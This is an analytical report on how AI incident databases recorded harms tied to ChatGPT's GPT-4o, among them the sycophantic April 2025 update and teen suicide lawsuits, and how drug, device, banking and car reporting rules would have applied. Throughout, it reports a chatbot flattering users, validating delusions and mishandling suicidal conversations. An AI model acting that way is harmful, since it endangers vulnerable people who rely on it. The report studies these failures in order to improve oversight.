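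The AIID's editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, and they count psychological harm. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), editors should ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A bad answer from a chatbot isn't enough by itself. Editors look for signs such as a user relying on it, repeated harmful exchanges or psychological injury. The guide dates from October 2026, after editors had made the 2025 entries, but it builds on their earlier practice.

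If a source describes a danger without a specific event, editors file it as an "issue". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed this category because reports that didn't qualify as incidents had piled up in the review queue. It also proposed "variants", which are separate events with the same system and similar causes and harms, because one AI system can produce a great many incidents. If a later article, lawsuit or regulator's response is about an event already in the database, editors add it to the existing incident as another report.

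The OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which relies on software instead of editors. By mid-2026 it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, about ten times as many entries as the AIID. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, in a version from September 2025, describes the process:

1. Event Registry, a news-tracking service, groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events and passes on those that concern AI.
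2. An OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, filters out events that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o then labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The same models label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary from three of the articles and fills in details such as the type of harm.
5. Software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and o3-mini judges whether the new one belongs with any of them.

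The OECD was therefore using GPT-4o to label news about lawsuits over GPT-4o. There is no evidence that this distorted the labels.

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or "series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. If the harm is plausible but hasn't happened, the event is a hazard. The definition doesn't mention mental health, but the monitor's entries include "Psychological" as a type of harm, so in practice it is covered.

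The OECD has also developed a common reporting framework, which it says countries can adapt to their own laws. It planned to accept public submissions to the monitor and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, but in September 2025 the monitor still drew only on the news.

### How they filed the cases

| Case | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 update | No known entry | No known entry |
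| Death of Adam Raine | One incident with eight reports | At least three entries |
| General pattern of harm | Some composite entries, though the guide favours "issue" | At least one incident and one hazard |

The April update may have an entry under a title that is hard to find. If it doesn't, the AIID's rules probably explain why. The update was a specific event involving a known model, but the examples that spread online showed silly or alarming answers, and most didn't show anyone clearly harmed by them. An editor following the current guide would probably classify that as an issue. It looks like a hazard under the OECD's definition, since OpenAI acknowledged that the behaviour could raise concerns about mental health. But the software may not have classified articles about a chatbot that flattered people as news of a danger.

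The AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded Adam Raine's death as *Incident 1192* (2025). Its editor dated the incident 11 April 2025, the day Raine died, and added it on 26 August, the day his parents sued. The death gave the editor a specific date for a harm that had allegedly built up since January. The entry uses "allegedly" and "reportedly" throughout.

That entry also includes material that goes well beyond one death. Editors attached The New York Times' investigation of the April update, which found nearly 50 mental health crises, a Washington Post article about a different child, and an OpenAI post on mental-health litigation, which they marked as the company's response. This keeps related sources together, but someone researching the update might not look for the fullest public account of it under one boy's name. Editors gave Zane Shamblin's death its own incident, although it might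 have qualified as a variant. The current guide allows separate incidents where merging would obscure the people involved.

The OECD's monitor split the Raine case into several entries. The first, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025), appeared when the family sued. The second, *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025), followed OpenAI's reply in court that November. The third, *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026), followed a campaign for legislation by Raine's mother. The case was probably split because the monitor's software adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events, so the monitor will keep recording new incidents for a court case that makes news for years.

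The software labelled the first two entries as incidents. Its explanation for the first begins with an allegation that ChatGPT "contributed to this harm" and concludes that the use of ChatGPT "has directly or indirectly led to injury or harm to a person", which no court had found. This is partly a result of the OECD's definition, which requires that an AI system "leads to" harm and makes no provision for untested claims. The software can therefore label such an event an incident only by treating the allegation as true.

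The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor labelled most of the articles about OpenAI's reply as incidents, but it labelled one from the Japanese news agency Jiji "Complementary Information" because the article did not establish that ChatGPT had caused the death. The AI Incident Database (AIID) avoids this problem by including the word "alleged" in its definition of an incident. The OECD's November entry also contains an article about American retailers' holiday advertising, which an editor would presumably have removed.

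There was a sharper contradiction in the entries about the general pattern. The software labelled the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Fatal Incidents*, which covers suicide, homicide and psychosis, as an incident. The stated reason was that the article "reports on actual harms and expert concerns based on observed cases". It labelled another entry, *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Therapy Cause Harm to Patients in California*, as a hazard, with the explanation "Since no actual harm is reported, it is not an AI Incident". Yet according to that entry's summary, chatbots "have caused harm" by worsening conditions such as psychosis. The OECD uses different models and different text for the label and the summary, which may explain the mismatch. Anyone who filtered the monitor for incidents would miss the second entry.

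It is less clear how the AIID treated the pattern of delusional conversations. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file aggregate studies as issues if the studies don't identify individual cases. But the AIID also contains composite entries, which cover a pattern or many people instead of one event and make its incidents very hard to count.

### What happens when researchers count the entries

Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure the problem in a 2026 workshop paper. One of them, Sean McGregor, also co-wrote the AIID's guide, so the team knew that database well but was not independent of it. Among conversations in which people in the United States sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, they asked in how many the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They compared 2024 with 2025.

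They first used a language model to search the AIID for matching entries. It found two for 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 for 2025:

- six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts
- three reports of safety tests in which researchers had drawn out harmful answers
- three composite entries

The model also estimated how many instances of harm each entry represented. The estimated total was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two of the composite entries account for nearly all of that increase. One covered OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

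The AIID recorded OpenAI's October figures as a single entry, alongside entries for individual deaths. Counting entries therefore gives a statement about more than a million people a week the same weight as a report about one person, even though it would far outweigh everything else in a count of harm.

The OECD's monitor, by contrast, overcounted the cases. Mengesha and colleagues found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composites and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The three 2025 cases had a harm count of four, presumably because one was a murder-suicide.

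| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIID individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| AIID assessed harm count | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | About 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| OECD entries | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times |
| OECD individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

The problem's apparent growth is either threefold or 55,000-fold, depending on the table row. Both databases show a threefold rise in individual cases, but the OECD's count is so small that one more death in 2024 would have reduced its rise to 1.5-fold.

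Even the record of deaths is incomplete. The cleaned OECD data include four deaths, but lawsuits filed by the end of 2025 concerned seven. The press covered the seven November suits largely as one story, so some of those deaths may have been in entries that the researchers removed as composites.

### An estimate of the conversations themselves

Because the databases could give only a lower bound, Mengesha and colleagues also estimated the number of conversations directly. They assumed that 18% of ChatGPT's weekly users were American, then used ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic to scale that number up to include users of other chatbots. They used OpenAI's October 2025 figure to assume that 0.15% of these people had a relevant conversation each week, and applied a rate of bad answers based on OpenAI's tests.

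The table shows the method at the start and end of the two years. The last row and the number of relevant conversations come from multiplying the study's inputs.

| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 140 million | 850 million |
| American weekly users of all chatbots | 34 million | 243 million |
| Relevant conversations a week (0.15%) | 51,000 | 365,000 |
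| Assumed share handled badly | 60% | 8% |
| Badly handled conversations a week | 31,000 | 29,000 |

Over the whole of 2024, the study estimated about 4 million relevant conversations, of which chatbots handled 2.4 million badly. In 2025 there were about 12 million, of which they handled 4 million badly. The harm per conversation was therefore:

- **2024:** 2.4 million ÷ 4 million = 0.60
- **2025:** 4 million ÷ 12 million = 0.33

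The rate fell by about 44% while the number of badly handled conversations rose by about two-thirds, because chatbot use tripled.

Mengesha and colleagues call this combination "mitigating". They sort trends into four groups according to whether exposure (here, the number of relevant conversations) and the harm rate per conversation are rising or falling. "Escalating" means that the harm rate is rising and exposure isn't falling. "Mitigating" means that exposure is rising but the harm rate is falling, which suggests that safeguards are working. The name sounds too comforting, since by these figures there were 1.6 million more bad conversations in 2025 than in 2024. They also warn that a mitigating trend can coexist with large and growing harm.

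The researchers then tested how easily errors could change the label. They assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and ran the comparison many times with randomly varied numbers. "Mitigating" (a falling harm rate) received 58.6% of the weight, "escalating" (a rising harm rate) 9.8% and "unclassifiable" 31.6%. A fall was therefore about six times as likely as a rise. These weights depend on the researchers' rough guesses about the size of their errors, so 58.6% isn't a measured probability that chatbots became safer.

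### How much weight the estimate can bear

The researchers assumed the 60% rate for 2024, so the division above only recovers their assumption. The rate comes from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, which the company had built around cases its models handled badly. Ordinary conversations about suicide will mostly be easier. If the true rate in 2024 was 6%, the total would be 240,000 bad conversations instead of 2.4 million, and no public data rules that out. An answer that fell short of OpenAI's standards also may not have encouraged self-harm.

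The study applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, although companies' training methods and users differ. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. Character.AI had far fewer users than ChatGPT but was popular with teenagers, and its characters tend to validate what users think. The study also applies the 0.15% figure, which is from late 2025, to conversations from almost two years earlier, before GPT-4o existed. It counts one conversation per user per week, but some users will have had several and others will have continued a single conversation for months.

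The direction of the trend is more believable than the totals. If the study overstated the rate of bad answers by the same factor in both years, the error would cancel out in a comparison of the two. The improvement also fits OpenAI's report that bad answers about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in ordinary use, though that figure comes from the same company.

The yearly totals correctly show 2025 as worse than 2024 overall, but they are quite misleading about the end of the year. The study assumed that chatbots handled 60% of these conversations badly in every month through July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Under those assumptions, badly handled conversations rose to roughly 145,000 a week in July and fell by about 80% by December.

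The same assumption hides the April update. A rate fixed at 60% from January 2024 to July 2025 can't rise in the week when OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic model. Even with better monthly data, a yearly comparison would probably miss the update's effect. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a problem that appears and disappears within a year.

### Why the press finds deaths and misses rates

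A harm reaches a public database only if someone notices it, connects it to the AI system and keeps a record, and the record then reaches a reporter and an editor. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the losses at each of these stages multiply. In a hypothetical process with six stages, if half the remaining cases were lost at each one, only about one in 64 would reach the database.

A teenager's death followed by a lawsuit passes these stages easily. The family has the chat records, the complaint is public, and reporters can name the company. A man who spends four months convinced that a chatbot is divine and then recovers may fail at the first stage, because nobody else knows about it. If he does tell someone, there may be no document or date, and a reporter who has covered ten such cases has little reason to write about another.

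News coverage also makes trends hard to interpret. In the OECD's talk *AI incidents analysis and trends*, the monitor's team reported that incidents were rising in number but stable as a share of all AI news events. Incidents may be growing in step with the use of AI, or journalists may only be writing more about AI every year. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn researchers not to treat the AIID's counts as safety rates without a sound estimate of exposure.

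Mengesha and colleagues conclude that incident reports alone are not enough for harms this private and widespread, and that surveys and data from the companies are also needed. Their own estimate illustrates the difficulty, because its two most important inputs, the share of users in crisis and the rate of bad answers, both came from one blog post that OpenAI chose to publish.

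## How do other industries report harms they already know about?

Drug companies, device makers, banks and car manufacturers generally have to report harms they already know about. Knowing about a harm mostly changes how they report it. An American drug company can put a known reaction in a periodic report instead of an urgent one. A European device maker can stop reporting a known side-effect case by case only if it has measured how often the side-effect occurs and watches for an increase. For European banks, repetition makes a report more likely, because several small incidents with the same cause can count as one major incident.

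Lawmakers did not write these rules for chatbots, and the FDA's device rules probably don't cover ChatGPT. They are still a good guide to what a law could require of a company that keeps shipping a product after acknowledging a fault in it.

### Drugs and the meaning of "unexpected"

In the United States, a drug company has 15 days to tell the FDA about any reaction that is both serious and unexpected. Under the regulation (eCFR, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*), a reaction is serious if it causes death, threatens life, or leads to a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Other important medical events can also qualify, and the FDA gives drug dependency as one example.

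A reaction is unexpected if the drug's current label doesn't list it, even if the company's scientists predicted it from the drug's chemistry. A reaction is also unexpected if it is more severe or more specific than anything on the label. For example, if the label mentions only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue is unexpected. This rule makes it hard for a company to avoid urgent reports by printing a vague warning.

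The company reports other reactions periodically, every three months for the first three years after approval and once a year after that. Each periodic report contains an individual case report for every known serious reaction and every minor one, along with an analysis and a list of what the company has done in response. The FDA still learns of these cases, but later. For a drug approved more than three years ago, the delay can reach 14 months, because a case may wait a year for the next anniversary of approval and the company then has 60 days to file. The FDA may never learn of known reactions that occur abroad, because periodic reports leave out foreign cases.

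Other parts of the rule would suit chatbots. A company must report a reaction whether or not it thinks the drug was to blame, and it can deny that the drug caused the harm when it files the report. Reactions to overdose and abuse count too. OpenAI blamed Adam Raine's death partly on his "misuse" of ChatGPT, but under a rule like this, misuse would not excuse the company from reporting the death.

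Each case report includes the dose, the lot number, the patient's medical history, and whether the reaction stopped when the patient went off the drug and returned when they resumed it. For a chatbot, the equivalents might be hours of conversation, the exact model version, and whether a delusion faded once the user stopped talking to it. Those details would help investigators judge whether a user's earlier illness explains the harm.

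In the European Union, the reporting deadline depends on how serious a reaction is, not on whether it was expected. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines, a company has 15 days to report any serious suspected reaction, including a death, even if the product information already lists it. It has 90 days to report non-serious reactions that occur in the EU. Regulators still consider expectedness when they assess a drug.

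### Comparing observed harm with expected harm

One report rarely proves that a drug caused a reaction, so regulators look for reactions that are reported more often than expected. They call this signal detection.

A common method uses only the reports themselves. It divides the share of a drug's reports that mention a reaction by the share for all other drugs:

proportional reporting ratio = (reports of the reaction with this drug ÷ all reports on this drug) ÷ (reports of the reaction with other drugs ÷ all reports on other drugs)

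Suppose that 30 of 1,000 reports on a new drug mention liver failure, and 1,000 of 100,000 reports on other drugs do. The shares are 3% and 1%, so the ratio is 3. Regulators often treat a ratio of 2 or more, with at least three cases, as a reason to investigate. The ratio doesn't measure how dangerous the drug is, because it is based only on reports, which leave out the patients who took the drug safely. Publicity can also distort the ratio, because doctors will report more liver failure if newspapers link it to the drug.

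The other main method compares the number of cases with the number expected anyway, which is the background rate multiplied by the number of people and the length of time. Among ChatGPT's users, about 72,000 suicides a year would be expected without any contribution from the chatbot. Chance alone would usually move that total by up to about 540 in either direction, so the 720 extra deaths from a 1% rise in risk would be just large enough to notice.

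That is true only if the background rate is exactly right. If the correct rate for ChatGPT's users were 9.1 per 100,000 instead of 9, the expected total would rise by 800, more than the whole effect. Nobody knows the rate that precisely, because ChatGPT's users differ from the world population in age, country and health. The April 2025 update is even harder to assess this way. Over five days, about 990 suicides would occur among 800 million people anyway, and a 1% increase would add only ten.

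### Medical devices and the price of an exemption

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 comes closest to giving companies an exemption for known harms. Article 87 requires a manufacturer to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died. It exempts an expected side-effect from these individual reports if the manufacturer meets all of the following conditions:

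- The product information clearly documents the side-effect.
- The technical documentation quantifies it.
- The manufacturer monitors it through trend reporting under Article 88.

Trend reporting means telling the authorities about a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of a harm. A medical device manufacturer has to choose its method and observation period in advance, and compares new results with the rate it has documented. Suppose it documented a side-effect in about 20 patients a year. In a later year, 22 cases would be ordinary variation, but 45 almost certainly would not. The manufacturer would have to report the larger rise if it could make the device's risks unacceptable when weighed against its benefits.

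A manufacturer that wants to stop reporting individual cases therefore has to find out how common the harm is, record the rate, and report any increase. Admitting the fault satisfies only the documentation condition, at most. OpenAI acknowledged its weakening safeguards but gave no rate, so under a rule like Article 87 it would have had to keep reporting each serious case.

Article 87 also allows periodic summaries of similar serious incidents when they are common and well documented, or when the manufacturer has found the cause or taken corrective action. But the manufacturer must first agree the format, content and frequency with an authority.

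The EU may soon loosen some of these duties. In December 2025 the Commission proposed giving manufacturers 30 days instead of 15 to report some serious incidents, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). The law firm Gleiss Lutz noted that the extra time would not apply to incidents involving a death, a serious deterioration in health or a threat to public health. Makers of higher-risk devices would also update their periodic safety reports every two years instead of every year.

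### How banks and online services add up small incidents

European cyber-security rules can make a computer failure reportable because it has happened before, whereas a drug reaction becomes less urgent to report once it is on the label. The Commission explains that repeated incidents with the same cause can indicate weaknesses in how a company manages risk.

Two sets of EU rules work this way. The first is NIS2, a general cyber-security directive, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) applies to services such as cloud computing, search engines and social networks. The second is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial firms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out the details.

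| | NIS2 rules for online services | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time window | At least two incidents within six months | At least two incidents within six months |
| Connection | Same apparent root cause | Same apparent root cause |
| Combined effect | Financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower | Enough to meet the test for a major incident |
| Checking for repeats | No set interval | Every month |

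Under DORA, an incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves malicious access that may lead to data losses or meets at least two other criteria. These include affecting more than 100,000 clients or 10% of those using the service, lasting more than 24 hours, costing more than €100,000, affecting two or more member states, and appearing in the media.

Suppose a bank's payment app has two million customers. In March it fails for 60,000 of them for an hour, and newspapers cover the failure. In May the same software fault affects another 60,000. Each failure meets only the publicity test, so neither is a major incident on its own. Together they affect 120,000 clients, which also meets the client test, so the bank must file one combined report under a rule that appears in Springflod's *Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025). A bank whose records don't show how many clients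 were affected must estimate the number.

The NIS2 version is much narrower because it adds together only the financial losses from repeated incidents. A single incident is reportable if it "has caused or is capable of causing" a death or considerable damage to someone's health, but milder harms to health are not combined, however many there are. For most companies, the financial threshold is €500,000, since the alternative of 5% of turnover is lower only if turnover is below €10 million.

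Schwab and colleagues report that Gomez and colleagues also found no such mechanism in the AI Act, so the EU had a working model in its financial rules and didn't copy it for AI. A chatbot rule based on DORA would need a measure of mild harm to users, because lost money and hours of downtime are poor measures of sycophancy.

### Cars and the counting of claims

American car manufacturers have to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) every quarter about deaths and injuries that people claim their vehicles caused. The regulation, in Center for Auto Safety's *49 CFR Part 579*, includes lawsuits and written demands for compensation as claims, even if the manufacturer denies them or later wins in court.

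Even the smallest vehicle manufacturers must report claims about deaths, according to NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting*. Manufacturers of at least 5,000 light vehicles a year list each death or injury incident separately, with the model, model year, date, place, number of people hurt and the part that allegedly contributed. They also report totals for consumer complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and reports from the field. According to the text in FindLaw, these duties cover roughly the past ten model years, including models the company no longer makes. A similar rule for chatbots would still have covered GPT-4o after its retirement.

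The quarterly reports are due 60 days after the quarter ends, so a claim that arrives on the first day of a quarter can take five months to reach NHTSA. But they cover known and unknown defects alike, and a manufacturer can't avoid filing them by disputing the cause.

Car companies must also give NHTSA copies of most notices they send to more than one owner or dealer about a defect, "whether or not such defect is safety-related". A defect here includes any unintended deviation from the design. Under a similar rule, chatbot companies would have to send the regulator any release note about a known limitation.

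NHTSA can release the death and injury reports unless a manufacturer successfully requests confidentiality. The agency automatically treats some other counts as confidential, but not death and injury data, according to its *Compendium for Motor Vehicles having an Annual Production of 500 or more*.

### What each rule would have produced for GPT-4o

The table shows what OpenAI would have filed about the events of April to October 2025 if all these rules had covered ChatGPT and had treated deaths in the United States as reportable. OpenAI learned of Adam Raine's death no later than 26 August 2025, when his parents sued. It could have learned of the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams from The Wall Street Journal, which reported them on 28 August.

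| Rule | April update | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| US drugs | The withdrawal, in a quarterly report due 11 June | Two urgent reports, on Raine and Soelberg, due 10 and 12 September |
| EU drugs | Any minor harm to health, within 90 days | The same two reports, with the same deadlines |
| EU devices | The withdrawal itself, around 28 April, if OpenAI acted to prevent serious harm | Two incidents with three deaths, due 5 and 7 September |
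| NIS2 | Nothing, unless losses exceeded €500,000 | Two incidents with three deaths, with first warnings due 27 and 29 August |
| DORA | One incident affecting more than 100,000 users for about five days, due by 27 April | Nothing |
| US cars | Copies of OpenAI's two posts, due 7 May and 6 June, and a count of complaints, due 29 August | One incident with one death, due 1 December |

Several entries depend on interpretation. The drug dates treat GPT-4o's release on 13 May 2024 as its approval and its system card as its label. The card described emotional reliance as apparently benign, so a suicide would count as unexpected because it is far more severe than anything on the label. The NIS2 and DORA entries assume that a flattering answer can count as an incident, which is doubtful because both sets of rules are mainly about the security and availability of computer systems. Those entries also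 assume that OpenAI recognised each problem on the day it received the news, although NIS2 gives a company time for an initial assessment before the reporting period starts.

Only the device rule and DORA would have led to a prompt report on the April update, because neither requires an injury first. Device makers must report corrective actions taken to reduce the risk of a serious incident. OpenAI could have argued that it withdrew the update because people found it annoying, but it acknowledged in its 2 May post that the behaviour could raise safety concerns. Under DORA, the size of the audience, the press coverage and the length of the episode would be enough to require a report if the service counted as critical.

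The number of deaths differs because the rules count different people. A drug report is about a patient, so Suzanne Adams, who was killed by her son, a ChatGPT user, would appear only in the account of his case. The device rule covers patients, users and "other persons", so it would count her. The car rule would also count her, but not until her estate sued in December, because that rule excludes media articles. The suits that families filed in November and December 2025 would have added six deaths in five incidents to a car-style report due on 2 March 2026, if OpenAI had received all the suits by the end of 2025.

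No rule in the table would have required OpenAI to report the figures it published in October, such as 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent. The drug rule covers adverse events "whether or not considered drug related", but it treats studies differently, and OpenAI's analysis of a sample of conversations would probably count as a study. The rule requires an urgent report from a study only if the company sees a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the reaction, and it leaves other study findings out of periodic reports. Without this exception, the rule might require a case report on each of those people, which would mean over 15 million reports a quarter.

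The table also leaves out most warnings from OpenAI's staff. Car companies have to send NHTSA copies of many employee reports about problems with vehicles on the road, including unverified ones. A similar rule would not cover the Slack discussion of the April update, which apparently took place before the update's release. It might cover later messages about the version in use, unless they were confidential communications with the company's lawyers.

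### Where the comparison with drugs and cars breaks down

The FDA has to approve a drug's label, but OpenAI decides what goes into its system cards, the nearest thing a chatbot has to a label. If American drug law applied to chatbots unchanged, a company could add psychosis and suicide to a system card and then report new cases more slowly. The EU's drug rule would be the safer model for chatbots because a death is urgent under it even if the documentation already lists that risk.

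Chatbots also change far more often than cars. A carmaker has to report a claim only if it identifies the make, model and model year, and those details usually describe the product well enough. The name GPT-4o covered both the April update and the milder version that OpenAI restored, and users had no easy way to tell them apart. A useful report would need the exact version, which OpenAI can normally look up. Later in 2025, OpenAI began moving sensitive conversations between models, so one conversation might involve several.

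Drug companies learn about many reactions from doctors, who can recognise an illness and know the patient's history. Chatbot companies have no comparable group reporting to them. The Danish study of psychiatric records found that clinicians sometimes write down harm from chatbots, but they have no established place to report it. Complaints from users are a poor substitute because people often like the behaviour that harms them. A count of complaints like the one used for cars would have missed the people who wrote to Sam Altman in March 2025 to say that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe, because they weren't complaining.

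Chatbot companies, however, know more than drug companies about how people use their products. A drug company rarely knows whether a patient took each pill, whereas OpenAI has a record of each message unless the user has deleted it.

This also avoids the need for the missing background rate, because a company can compare a model's behaviour this week with its behaviour last week without knowing how many people would have become ill anyway. Suppose 170,000 users a day show signs of suicidal planning, roughly what OpenAI's weekly estimate implies, and 1% of them receive a harmful answer. That is about 1,700 harmful answers a day, and chance would usually change that number by no more than about 80. If an update raised the rate to 1.1%, there would be about 170 more a day, and the company could notice within a day.

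A trend report on harmful answers could therefore detect a bad update long before a trend report on deaths could. It would need a stable definition of a harmful answer and software that applied it consistently, but OpenAI has warned that its measurements will keep changing. With this many users, even a trivial change could be statistically significant. The device rule addresses this by covering only increases that could also affect the balance of benefits and risks.

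It also matters who receives the reports. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the manufacturer doesn't report properly, but nobody approves chatbots for sale in the United States. Bommasani and colleagues thought that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks that AI reports uncover, and that reviewing those regulators' powers would show where they needed new ones.

### How well the older regimes work

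Even long-established reporting systems miss most of the harm they are meant to find. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting and found that, in the median study, 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often. Harm from chatbots would probably be reported even less often than harm from drugs, at least initially, because fewer people suspect chatbots as a cause and no profession has a habit of reporting it.

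Companies with a clear legal duty also fail to report. In January 2015 Honda agreed to pay $70 million in penalties after failing to tell NHTSA about 1,729 claims of death or injury over about 11 years, as well as some warranty claims. Honda had received those claims, so difficulty finding victims did not cause the failure. A chatbot regulator would need the power to inspect a company's records, because an empty report could mean either that the company had received no claims or that it had left them out.

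Summary reporting of known harms can also hide them from the public. For years the FDA let makers of certain medical devices report familiar problems in bulk, and it kept those reports out of its public database. Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into a separate, hidden database since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the hidden one contained nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. Surgeons who checked the public figures would have thought the staplers were much safer than they were. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old reports.

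## Is a known and recurring behaviour an incident at all?

A death or serious injury can be an incident even if the behaviour behind it was already known. It is harder to say whether the behaviour itself is an incident when nobody can identify a particular victim. Two arguments suggest that it isn't, one based on the purpose of incident reports and the other on the meaning of the word "incident". Neither justifies leaving a known behaviour out of reporting altogether, but the argument about purpose does support reporting it in a different form.

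### What can a report add if the fault is already public?

The argument about purpose goes like this:

1. Incident reports exist to tell authorities about dangers they don't know about.
2. Once a company has publicly acknowledged a behaviour, the authorities know about it.
3. The behaviour therefore belongs in the product's documentation, and reporting it as an incident would add nothing.

Reports can be useful even when a harm is already known, though there is good support for the claim that they are mainly for finding unknown dangers. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, argue for adverse event reporting partly because many risks of advanced AI depend on context and may appear only after release. Bommasani and colleagues also put unanticipated harms first in their list of the benefits of reporting, but they include two benefits that don't depend on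 the harm being new: reports give regulators data for their own risk assessments, and may encourage companies to adopt standard ways of reducing harm.

Reports also help correct problems. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the founding paper of the AI Incident Database, gives the example of a product manager who finds past incidents and adds requirements to reduce the risk of a repeat. A database with that aim would make little sense if it didn't count repeats. A report also holds a company to account in a way that its own announcement can't, because an authority can ask what the company left out. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats the policy goal as one of seven dimensions in the design of a reporting system, so claiming that reports have a single purpose already assumes one design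 over others.

The claim that the authorities already know is even weaker. A highway authority may know that drivers take a bend too fast, but it needs crash reports to learn how often they leave the road, how badly they are hurt, and whether a new warning sign has helped. In its post of 2 May 2025, OpenAI described the behaviour, the dates and a probable cause, but didn't say how many users had received a harmful answer, how bad the worst answers were, or whether anyone had come to harm.

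A company can both document a fault and report it. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has proposed that incident reports include documentation such as system cards. The company could then include its earlier disclosure in the report rather than treat it as a reason not to file one.

The argument is right that a regulator would learn nothing from a thousandth report stating only that ChatGPT had flattered someone. A count would be more useful, much like the periodic reports American drug companies file on expected reactions, but it would still be a report with a recipient and a deadline.

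### Did sycophancy depart from what OpenAI intended?

The other argument depends on defining an incident as a departure from intended performance, which is roughly how the European Commission's draft guidance describes it. Under that definition, a behaviour that training reliably produces may not qualify. OpenAI rewarded answers that users liked, users tended to like agreement, and the model learned to agree, so on this view a sycophantic answer was normal performance.

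The word "intended" is ambiguous here. OpenAI noted that its Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so each sycophantic answer departed from the company's written standard, even though the reward signals that actually shaped the model made such answers predictable. The argument works only if "intended" means what the reward signals encouraged. A company would be unwise to say so in public, because it would be claiming that it meant to flatter people in distress.

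People who collect AI incidents don't require a system to have departed from its normal behaviour. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, the database includes cases where an AI system did harm without any technical failing, such as malicious deepfakes. The OECD's definition also covers harm from the use of a system, so a system that works as designed can still be involved in an incident.

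### Stafford Beer's maxim

The British management consultant Stafford Beer held that "the purpose of a system is what it does", often shortened to POSIWID. He used the phrase in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) and returned to it in lectures. In *What is cybernetics?*, an address given in Spain, Beer (2002) called it "bald fact" and a better starting point than anyone's good intentions. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, goes further and recommends assuming that "the machine is never broken" and that a system produces exactly what it was designed to produce.

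For sycophancy, the maxim is most useful as a warning about the word "accident". If a firm pays its sales staff only by commission and they keep overselling, it can't call each bad sale an accident. Likewise, a developer that keeps rewarding a model for pleasing users shouldn't describe the sycophancy this regularly produces as a series of mishaps.

This applies better to some of GPT-4o's history than to the rest. OpenAI began withdrawing the April update within days, which suggests it did not want the result. But the version it restored was also sycophantic, and OpenAI later sold access to GPT-4o after measuring its replacement as less sycophantic. The blogger Scott Alexander dislikes the maxim, but his *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* includes readers' defences of it. One reader argued that anyone who keeps a system running after learning its outcomes has tacitly accepted them.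 That argument fairly describes OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o from May 2025 onwards.

Alexander's main objection is that a foreseen side effect is not a purpose. New York's buses emit carbon dioxide, but their purpose is to carry people. He also proposes testing a claim about purpose by whether it predicts behaviour. A cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients would welcome a cheap way to cure more, and would never sabotage its doctors to keep the rate at two-thirds. The hospital's purpose is therefore to cure as many patients as it can, and the two-thirds rate is a result.

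OpenAI's conduct mostly passes this test. It withdrew its most flattering model and added sycophancy tests to its release process, which a company that aimed to flatter users would not have done. This fits better with wanting users' approval and tolerating some sycophancy to get it.

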